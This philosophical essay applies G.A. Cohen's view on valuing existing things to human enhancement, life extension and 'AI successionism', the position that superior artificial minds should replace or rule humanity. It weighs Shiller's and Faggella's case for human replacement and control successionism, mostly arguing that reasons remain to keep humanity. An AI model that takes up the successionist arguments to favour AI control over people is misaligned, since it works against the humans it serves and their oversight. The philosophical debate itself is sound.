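Some of Nebel's examples suggest that a group can have a good of its own. What was good for the Nazi Party was often terrible for its members, and the end of a friendship could be bad for the friendship even if both friends were happier afterwards. If it makes sense to say this about friendships, it seems we can also say it about humankind, which is at least as unified as many friendships and has lasted far longer.

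But friendships and political parties have aims, or at least activities that can go better or worse. A choir exists to sing, so we can say that losing its tenors is bad for it. Humankind has no purpose by which we could judge how well it is doing. Nebel mentions that things might be good for natural kinds by making them better specimens of their kind. On that view, we can say that sharp claws are good for a particular tiger, but not whether having more tigers in a thousand years would be good for the species.

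When biologists say that inbreeding is bad for a species, they usually mean that it makes the animals sickly and the species more likely to die out. This way of speaking assumes that dying out is itself bad for the species, which is the question we are asking.

Even if humankind has a good, we may doubt that we should promote it for humankind's sake. Sumner's doubt about mountains applies here too, because humankind has no point of view apart from those of its members. If we took its good seriously, we would have some reason to press reluctant people into having children, so that humankind could last longer. The reason might be very weak, and people's rights would rule out acting on it, but it is strange that we would have such a reason at all.

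So whether humankind passes Nebel's test depends on a question he leaves open. Anyone who thinks bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem should probably also think extinction would be bad for humankind. Someone who thinks only sentient beings have a good should say the childless future is bad for nobody, but they can still agree with Frick and Scheffler that it would be a great loss, because neither Frick nor Scheffler needs to claim that humankind has a good of its own.

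### Which changes would end humanity?

When parents alter their children gradually, there is no death or last generation to object to. Suppose human nature consists of fifty central traits and each generation changes one of them. Every child shares forty-nine of these traits with its parents, but after fifty generations none of the original traits remain. If humankind continues as long as each generation descends from the one before, it survives the whole series. If it continues only as long as people have most of the original traits, it ends about halfway through, though nobody at the time would notice anything unusual.

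Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in the debate about human enhancement, or improving people beyond what good health requires. Pugh and colleagues consider drugs that would make people cleverer, kinder or more cheerful, treatments that would greatly extend life, and ways of strengthening or weakening love. They conclude that Cohen's view provides no general objection to such enhancements and may even support some of them.

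Pugh and colleagues first point out that other values can outweigh the bias. They report that Cohen says in the finished essay that justice always trumps conservatism, which is firmer than his remark about the ingredients of a cake. Together with his luck egalitarianism, this seems to support a good deal of genetic enhancement, since luck gives some people greater talents than others. Pugh and colleagues also cite Ingmar Persson and Savulescu's argument that we may need to make people morally better to reduce the risk that a few of them will destroy the human race. In that case, we might have to give up part of human nature to preserve humankind.

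Pugh and colleagues then argue that changing a thing differs from replacing it. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain what it is, but "not therefore exactly as" it is. The college has survived the addition of plumbing and electricity, and the move from quills to typewriters and then computers. It would not survive so well if someone built even a beautiful glass tower in the middle of the main quad, or turned the chapel into a gym. Pugh and colleagues call a change *organic* if it respects existing value, as adding electricity did, and they connect this with continuity in form and function and with our sense of a shared history.

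Almost nobody regrets that average IQ scores have risen over several generations, or that people have become less violent over a much longer period. But slowness alone doesn't make a change organic. Pugh and colleagues point out that building the glass tower very slowly wouldn't make it any less of an intrusion, while an electrician might wire the college discreetly in a week. They suggest that speed matters only for some radical changes, which perhaps nobody could make quickly without breaking our sense of continuity with the past.

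Pugh and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what makes a change organic, which is an important gap. In easy cases, such as the gym and the wiring, we can tell without a theory whether something respects existing value, but we can't be as confident about our descendants. The one example they find fairly clear comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who imagines altering the human race so that all babies are girls. They think this would be a radical break in the human species, and that Cohen's view gives us a reason against it even if the outcome would be better. But the chain of descent would be unbroken, so if we still regret the change, we must care about something besides descent.

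Pugh and colleagues also reject the suggestion that anyone who wants to improve human beings is disloyal to them. In one example, Charles loves his wife, Charlotte, but his envy is ruining their marriage. Therapy hasn't worked, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. Charlotte would have replaced him if she had left him for a less envious man, but when she encourages him to take the drug, she is trying to keep him and may be acting out of love. The argument is convincing for a living person who stays the same individual. It is less clear that it applies to later generations, because parents who choose a less envious child aren't improving anybody they already have.

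### Human values or one's own

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement for a different reason. He argues that it would cut us off from what we value as human beings. His example is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless "pod people". Agar thinks it would be a mistake for a human being to become a pod person, because human values are valuable to us as humans. He doesn't think being a pod person is objectively bad, since pod people are satisfied with their lives.

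Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, compares this view with Cohen's, and reports Pugh and colleagues' suggestion that we might have reason to preserve our nature as it is, because we are a source of value. But Davies thinks what matters is how important a value is to the person who has it, and he doubts that it matters whether the value is typical of our species. He imagines a young radical who fears that she will grow up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism isn't inhuman, but she may have as good a reason to resist the change as she would have to resist the pods. And becoming a pod person might not be so bad for someone who hated having emotions and wanted above all to lose them.

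He therefore concentrates on relationships. If one partner became vastly more intelligent than the other, the couple might no longer be able to love each other as equals. Agar also thinks that if both partners became more intelligent, they would probably develop different interests. Davies finds this too pessimistic, since a music lover with a better brain would probably still love music, and clever people enjoy plenty of simple things. But he accepts that the risk gives many people some reason to be careful.

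Like Pugh and colleagues, Davies denies that a gradual loss is always harmless. He describes a young couple in love who go into politics and slowly drift apart until their marriage is only useful for winning votes. They look back on their early love as naive and have no regrets. Davies thinks that if they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reasons to resist it, even though the change was gradual and they came to approve of the result. That seems right, and we could say the same about a long series of alterations to human nature. But the couple's reason belongs to them, because it was their love. If Davies is right that conservative reasons of this kind are personal, we have them to resist losing our own values, but it is unclear whether we have them to resist our distant descendants' losing values that we happen to share.

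### Changing people to keep their way of life

The Irish legal scholar John Danaher goes further than Pugh and colleagues, and argues that conservatives should make the development of enhancements a priority. In outline, the argument that Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, gives is this:

1. We ought to maintain our current set of values, even if a future set might be better.
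2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help us to maintain our current values and protect them from other technologies.
3. So we ought to give priority to biomedical enhancement.

He uses "biomedical enhancements" to mean drugs and implants that work on or in the body, as opposed to machines that do things for us. He fears automation and artificial intelligence because they threaten the satisfaction that people get from skilled work, their ability to understand and take part in the decisions that govern them, and their sense of having achieved things by their own efforts. For example, a hospital might use a more precise robot to replace a surgeon who has spent her life mastering her craft. Its patients might do better, but she would lose much of what gave her life meaning. Danaher thinks that if the hospital had instead paid for drugs that steadied her hands and improved her concentration,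 it might have had the better results and kept the surgeon.

He considers the objection that a conservative should resist both the machines and the drugs. He agrees that this would probably be ideal, but doubts that it is feasible, because automation is so deeply embedded in the economy and everyday life. He also admits that the machines may develop much faster than the drugs, but replies that this strengthens the case for giving priority to enhancement. It does so only if the extra effort has a reasonable chance of success.

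Danaher's premise about values is stronger than anything Cohen claimed. Cohen gives us a pro tanto reason to keep valuable things, while Danaher says that we *ought* to maintain our current values. Danaher also applies the bias to the set of values that underlies our way of life, whereas Cohen applied it to particular things that have value. For example, a hospital could conserve the value of skilled work by keeping this surgeon or by training another one in her place. Still, Danaher's argument shows that conserving how people live may require us to alter their bodies and minds, so someone who wants to conserve both human nature and our way of life may have to choose.

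### Longer lives or new generations

Life extension raises the same kind of conflict. Pugh and colleagues describe a man called Edward, whose father died at seventy-two regretting the things he hadn't done. Edward takes drugs that will stop him ageing and give him another thirty years. If his life is valuable, the drugs conserve something valuable, as a mason does when he replaces crumbling stone. A conservative might reply that our present lifespan is worth keeping because it is the one we have. But then it would also have been slightly regrettable when people stopped dying at forty, and Pugh and colleagues think this regret would not matter.

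They note that Cohen's view has a radical implication for future generations, since it seems to favour extending and improving the lives of people who exist over bringing new people into existence. Suppose the Earth can support ten billion people, and a drug could keep everyone now alive healthy for as long as the planet lasts. If they all took it, there would be no room for children. Nobody would die, humankind would go on existing, and people might keep every trait they have now except mortality, but Scheffler's chain of generations would stop. Valuing the people who exist gives us a strong reason to give them the drug, while valuing the succession of generations gives us a reason to let them grow old and make room for others. Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things doesn't establish which of these should take priority.

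## Does the distinction justify keeping humanity if better beings could replace it?

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that if we learn how to design artificial creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should arrange our own extinction so that they can have the Earth's resources.

Shiller doesn't want anyone to kill or coerce people, or to stop them from having natural children. Humans could raise artificial children in place of natural ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. The last humans needn't be lonely, he says, because they would have each other and their artificial descendants. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do, and he leaves open whether carrying on as we are would be wrong.

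### How Shiller reaches his conclusion

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, feel joy and write novels. He also assumes that we could leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty and the decline of our bodies in old age. His argument is roughly this:

1. We shouldn't benefit ourselves at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice changes who will exist.
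2. If we accept this, we should also accept that we ought to benefit future generations greatly when it costs us comparatively little, even if our choice changes who will exist.
3. We will be able to give artificial beings much better lives than humans have, using the resources that humans would have used.
4. Replacing ourselves gradually would cost the people now alive comparatively little.
5. So we should replace ourselves.

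Most of the dispute is about premise 2. Suppose people in 2200 will have lives worth 60 if we cut pollution and 40 if we don't. Different people will be alive in each case, so nobody in 2200 can complain that our pollution made her worse off. Shiller thinks that if polluting is still wrong, it must be wrong because we chose a lower level of well-being over a higher one. But a generation that has human children with lives worth 60, when it could have created artificial ones with lives worth 100, also chooses the lower level.

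Shiller doubts that the future has a course of its own when so much depends on what we choose. This counts against the reply that pollution pushes the future off course, whereas having ordinary children leaves it alone. He adds that most policies with large effects will do some harm in the distant future. If we had reasons to avoid those harms but no reasons to provide benefits, we would have to reject many policies that do more good than harm.

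Shiller then considers what might be valuable about us that our successors would lack. If struggle and failure make our lives more meaningful, we could give our successors the best amount of both, which is unlikely to be the amount we have. If diversity is valuable, artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do. We might cure our own faults, but he expects starting afresh to be easier, and we would still need a great deal of farmland. We might also be valuable because undirected natural forces produced us. By definition, artificial creatures can't share this feature, but Shiller thinks it is ad hoc to treat it as a chief virtue.

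Cohen wouldn't need to find such a feature. The owner of the bronze statue can admit that the new statue has everything that made the old one beautiful, and more, and still be loyal to the old one. Even if Shiller matched every valuable human trait with an equal or better one, he would not have answered Cohen.

### The successionists

*Alignment and succession*, an essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the name "successionism". One of its best-known advocates is Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who interviews scientists and philosophers about the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future", as he puts it in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. According to a WIRED article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he thinks the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create something so powerful and wise that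 we would gladly let it decide the future of life instead of humanity.

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes attending a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness, with its capacity for moral value, to a flame, and humanity to a torch that happens to carry it. If AI could spread the flame much further and produce forms of value we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

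Cohen complained that people who happily replace a statue treat it as a mere vessel of beauty. Faggella thinks we should see humanity as a vessel too, like his torch. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". In October 2026 Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to be endorsing our replacement.

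Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who hope for posthuman beings reject AI successionism because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of us, who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Even some successionists seem to want a connection with the beings that replace us. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out, since AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

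Shiller is concerned with well-being and Faggella with a wider range of moral value, but both compare possible futures by how much value they contain, and neither thinks it matters in itself who has it. Shiller isn't strictly a maximiser, because his principle applies only to great improvements that require comparatively little sacrifice from us. He recognises that we are attached to our species, but he finds no weighty justification for wanting it to last.

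### Better in what way?

We need Cohen's distinction to object to replacement only if the successors would be better than us, since otherwise even a maximiser would have no reason to prefer them. Shiller accepts that we may reasonably doubt whether artificial minds can be conscious, or whether we could ever know that they were. But he warns people who reject his conclusion not to rely on this doubt, because we may learn more about minds and then have to face the moral question.

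The word "better" also needs a measure. *Alignment and succession* argues that successionists choose impressive quantities without asking what having the most of them would be like. If complexity matters, for example, one standard mathematical measure of it gives random noise the highest score. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel discusses what might make a future being matter more than a human. If pleasure counts, it might be a machine capable of vastly more pleasure than we are. If rationality counts, it would need superior reasoning, and other views emphasise activities such as close friendship. A machine that felt constant bliss but had no thoughts or friends would be superior only on the view that pleasure counts.

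A being with a better life also need not be more valuable. A woman in constant pain has a worse life than her healthy sister, but she matters just as much. The new statue in Cohen's example is itself better than the old one, whereas Shiller's successors might only be better off. To conclude that they should replace us, we have to add up well-being across lives, as Anna, who cares only about how much beauty there is, adds up beauty across statues.

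### One proposal and six ways of valuing

Suppose we settle these questions in the successors' favour. Every human freely decides to have no more children and lives out a long, comfortable life. Artificial minds with much better lives than ours then replace us.

| Way of valuing humanity | Verdict on the proposal | Who has the reason |
|---|---|---|
| For its value alone | Accept, because the artificial future contains more value | Anyone, human or not |
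| As the particular thing it is (particular value) | Reason to refuse, if humankind is a valuable thing in its own right | Anyone, human or not |
| Out of attachment | Reason to refuse | Anyone who in fact values humanity |
| For its own good | Reason to refuse only if dying out is bad for humankind itself | Anyone, human or not |
| As ours (personal value) | Reason to refuse | Humans who care about humanity as theirs, and others for their sake |
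| As given | Reason not to treat the human race as a design to improve, though Cohen doesn't say how far this goes | Anyone tempted to remake humanity |

These reasons differ most clearly when people stop caring about humanity. *Alignment and succession* suggests that successionism appeals to people in San Francisco partly because they see so much human misery and incompetence next to gleaming technology. Suppose everyone came to feel this way, and the last generation was glad to be the last. Its members would no longer cherish humanity as theirs, so attachment would give them no reason to refuse replacement. On Cohen's view, humanity's particular value would still give them a reason to refuse, and they would be mistaken about that value.

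Someone who accepts human nature as given can agree with Shiller that we are unlikely to have the ideal lifespan or the ideal amount of misery, because she never claimed otherwise. But she presumably wants doctors to cure cancer, and Cohen doesn't explain why she may accept the cure and refuse the successors. Perhaps the difference is that the cure helps people who already exist. If so, her objection to the successors depends on valuing those people, and the idea of accepting what is given adds little.

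The proposal would also end many other valuable things. Human families would end, and so would every religious community whose members must be human, though the successors could look after the *Pietà* and might elect each other to fellowships at All Souls. Cohen would count the end of each such family and community as a further loss, even if the successors had richer communities.

### How large a gain would be enough?

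Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 and the successors' would be worth 110. With a bias of 50 in favour of humanity, we should refuse to be replaced. But successionists expect a gain much larger than 10. If the successors' future would be worth 800, only a bias of more than 700, seven times the value of humanity's future, would justify refusing. Even the extreme conservative whom Quigley imagines, who counts familiar things as three times as valuable as they are, would put humanity's future at 300 and accept replacement.

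A conservative could reply that the 800 shouldn't count in full. If Nebel is right that coming into existence can't benefit anyone, we have no reason to create the successors for their own sake. Shiller would ask how people who say this can object to pollution, since the people who would live in a cleaner world don't exist yet either.

Frick's claim that humanity has final value suggests an answer. Someone who values humanity wants it to continue and to do well, so she has a reason not to leave a ruined planet to later generations, whoever they turn out to be. That reason doesn't require her to replace them with artificial minds, just as caring about a choir's future doesn't require its members to give their hall to a better orchestra. She can therefore accept premise 1 of Shiller's argument and reject premise 2.

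A drawback of this answer is that it makes our duties to future people depend on their being part of humanity, so it doesn't explain why it would be wrong to create artificial minds that suffered terribly. She can explain this separately, since such minds would exist and their lives would be bad for them. But she has to deny that we have an equally strong reason to create minds that would be happy. Many people already think this way about children, believing it is wrong to have a child who would live in agony but not wrong to remain childless.

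If she is wrong about this, and we have strong reasons to create as much happiness as we can, a bias of any ordinary size will not justify keeping humanity when the replacement would be vastly better. Cohen's view would then change the verdict only when the gain from replacement was modest or uncertain. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100. There is a 60 per cent chance that the successors would be conscious and have a future worth 180, and a 40 per cent chance that they would feel nothing and have a future worth 0. The expected value of replacement is 108, so a maximiser should go ahead, while someone with a bias of only 10 towards humanity should refuse.

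So the bias moves the burden of proof. A successionist has to show that the successors would probably be better by enough to make up for losing humanity, whereas for a maximiser the smallest expected gain is enough. The burden is heavier because the loss would be permanent. We could change our minds about the successors until people stopped having children, but we couldn't bring humanity back a century later if we learned that the successors had never felt anything.

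The bias matters much less if humanity is about to end. *Why I am not a successionist* opposes choosing successors because they would be better, but accepts that we should try to build a worthy one if extinction is nearly inevitable. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction, but they also suggest planning for a successor that could preserve and hand down this value if we were on the brink of extinction. Cohen could agree, because we can't keep a thing that is certain to be lost, so creating a successor to it wouldn't be disloyal.

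### Making new minds without giving up the old

Cohen's view gives us a reason to keep what we have, but we can do that and still make something new alongside it. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that creating artificial beings could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own deaths. Someone who accepts Cohen's view could welcome the creation of such beings, because it needn't destroy anything.

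Faggella's image of the torch supports the same conclusion. One torch can light another and go on burning, so the wish to spread consciousness is not by itself a reason to end humanity. For that, he also needs to claim that we would get in the way, or that there isn't room for both us and the better beings.

Shiller gives the second of these reasons, arguing that humans use land and materials that would support more well-being if artificial creatures had them. Suppose humans keep 5 per cent of the Earth's resources and the successors use the rest. If value rises in proportion to resources, the human part is worth 5 and the artificial part 760, for a total of 765. That is 35 less than the 800 we could have by giving everything to the successors. A bias of 50 exceeds this loss, so it can justify keeping a place for humanity, though it was far too small to justify refusing the successors altogether.

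Shiller himself says that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, and he doubts that it matters whether a species has more members than that. If humankind is the thing we value, a few thousand people might be enough to preserve it. But that might not satisfy Cohen, any more than keeping All Souls open with only two fellows would. A few thousand people could have children and tell stories, but they couldn't maintain hundreds of languages or most of the arts and sciences. With 5 per cent of the Earth, humanity might number half a billion, roughly the world's population in 1600, and could probably keep much more of what we value about it.

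Humans could also survive without being in charge. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes "experiential successionism", the view that a world whose only conscious beings were AIs could be as good as ours or better, from "control successionism", the view that humans shouldn't be the ones to steer the future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule us permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying.

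Cohen's All Souls example is more helpful here than his statue example. Humanity under a benevolent machine would be like the college after it accepted the donor's money, because it would still exist but would have lost its independence. Whether we would then have lost the thing we valued depends on how central self-government is to humanity. Most people throughout history have had little say in how they were ruled, and nobody thinks they weren't part of humanity. But their rulers were human, so it isn't clear how much we can infer from this about rule by machines. Losing self-government might be a grave loss either way, and we could object to it without any theory about valuing existing things.

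### The successors' equal claim

If we create the successors and they turn out to be as valuable as Shiller hopes, they will be existing things with final value. Cohen's reason for keeping humanity will then also be a reason for keeping them. If humans later switched them off to make room for more human children, they would be treating the successors in the way Cohen says we shouldn't treat a statue.

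On O'Brien's C3, we have a reason to conserve whatever will exist regardless of our choice. Before we create the successors, this includes humanity but not beings we might decide never to make, so Cohen's reason favours humanity most clearly while we are still deciding. Once the successors exist, it favours both. This creates an awkward incentive, because a company that wanted artificial minds to inherit the Earth could strengthen those minds' claim by making many of them before anyone could object.

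Once humanity and its successors both exist, we shouldn't replace either under Cohen's principle, but the principle doesn't settle how they should share the Earth. The next human child and the next artificial mind don't exist yet, so neither has a conservative claim to the resources it would need. Other principles might favour the successors. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books about which beings matter morally, raises the possibility that if consciousness gives a being moral standing, the interests of AI systems could together outweigh ours. Cohen also thought that justice takes priority over conservatism, so if the successors were entitled to a fair share, we couldn't refuse it on the ground that humanity was here first.

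If the successors did replace us, Cohen's principle would protect them and not us. If humans had died out and artificial minds found a store of frozen human embryos, they could bring humanity back by giving up the Earth and ceasing to exist. Cohen's principle would give them a reason to keep what exists, which would then be themselves. Those who had loved humans might have a reason to restore us out of attachment, but it would be surprising if they were obliged to die out to do it.

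If what matters is how much value exists, as successionists hold, Faggella's worthy successor should make way as soon as it can create something better than itself, and so should whatever comes after it. An artificial mind that wanted its own kind to last would therefore have a reason to accept Cohen's view, and if it accepted the view consistently, it would also have a reason not to replace us.

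### Is it prejudice to favour humanity?

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital forms of life. Musk replied that he was pro-human, according to the story reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Shiller makes a more careful version of the charge. He finds it understandable that creatures attached to their own existence would resist his conclusion, but says such attachments also lead people to favour their own sex or race, so we should do our best to set them aside. The economist Robin Hanson similarly accuses people who worry about AI of treating the machines as alien and wanting too much control over the values that shape the future. Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's criticism implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

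We can test whether someone is prejudiced in favour of humans by reversing the roles. Imagine a planet inhabited only by artificial minds, which are considering whether to die out and let slightly happier humans replace them. Someone who favours humans as such would support the change. Cohen's principle gives us a reason to oppose it, because the artificial minds are the valuable beings that already exist. So valuing humanity in Cohen's way isn't favouritism towards our own species, though critics can still call it a bias towards the status quo.

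Personal value is more open to the charge, because it does depend on the fact that humanity is ours. The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this sort of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that we can favour human beings without thinking they matter to the universe. In his view there is no cosmic point of view from which they could matter or fail to matter, and we have to judge from a human one. He also thought the comparison with racism was misleading. Racists usually defend their behaviour with false claims about the people they mistreat, whereas the thought that someone is human seems to give us a reason to help her by itself.

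Williams imagines benevolent and fair-minded aliens who come to understand us well and conclude that it would be better to remove us. He thinks that if we had to defend ourselves, we could appropriately ask anyone who supported them, "Which side are you on?" The question seems right when someone is trying to get rid of us. It is less clearly right for Shiller's proposal, in which humans choose to be the last generation and nobody attacks them. A woman who decided not to have children because she admired the artificial minds she knew wouldn't be betraying anybody.

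Several recent replies to the successionists also appeal to loyalty. In her essay for Vox, Samuel argues that value is always value *to* someone and that "we're valuable to us". This goes further than Cohen, who was willing to agree that one thing is more valuable than another but still refused to exchange them. If Samuel is right, the successionist can say that the successors would be better only from some particular point of view. But then it is hard to say that a world containing only tortured animals would be bad, unless the animals' point of view counts. If it does, the successors' point of view would presumably count too.

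*Why I am not a successionist* relies on a preference for one's own kind, which it compares to preferring one's relatives to strangers with similar traits. It accepts that our descendants may be as different from us as we are from our apelike ancestors, but it objects to a process like this one: chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. *Alignment and succession* recommends a "certain territoriality", meaning that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that this is best for the universe.

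These replies will persuade only people who already share the loyalty. One reader of *Alignment and succession* answered that he felt no more attachment to a human civilisation 10,000 years from now than to one of posthuman AIs, since he expected neither to share his values. Another pointed out that the AIs could be territorial too. Partiality can explain why humans should side with humans. But if it lets each group pursue its own goals without justifying them to others, it also seems to let the successors take over the universe because they want it, and to let the people building them ignore anyone who objects.

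The same essay contains a parable that is closer to Cohen. Someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that are greener and livelier than the real ones, and the visitor protests that he likes real plants. He doesn't need Cohen's distinction to object, because a plastic forest lacks much of what makes forests good. A reader improved the example by describing a living forest with trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, peaches and walnuts overhead, and no mosquitoes. He would be happy to see it replace many ordinary forests, though not all of them, because he values variety. If someone still had a reason to keep an ordinary forest near her home, and would have that reason even if she lived elsewhere, it would be the kind Cohen describes.

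Lavazza and Vilaça say that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. This defence of humanity doesn't depend on partiality, but it also differs from Cohen's. Shiller's successors would have all these traits too, so their argument gives us a reason to prevent the end of such beings, but not to prefer ourselves to others like us in these respects.

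It may eventually matter which of these arguments could persuade the successors. *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter to future AI systems published in 2025, tries to give them reasons for preserving humanity that aren't merely human ones. It suggests that they may learn more about why humanity is worth keeping, which would be too late if they had already destroyed us. It also asks whether their identity might partly depend on ours. If they came to see us as their makers or ancestors, humanity could have personal value for them, as Ruth's oak does for her because her grandmother planted it. Neither reason would persuade successors who were sure they had nothing more to learn from us and felt no connection with us. Williams's question wouldn't persuade them either, since they could answer that they were on their own side. Cohen's principle would still apply to them, because it gives anyone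 a reason to keep an existing valuable thing, though they, like us, could decide that something else mattered more.
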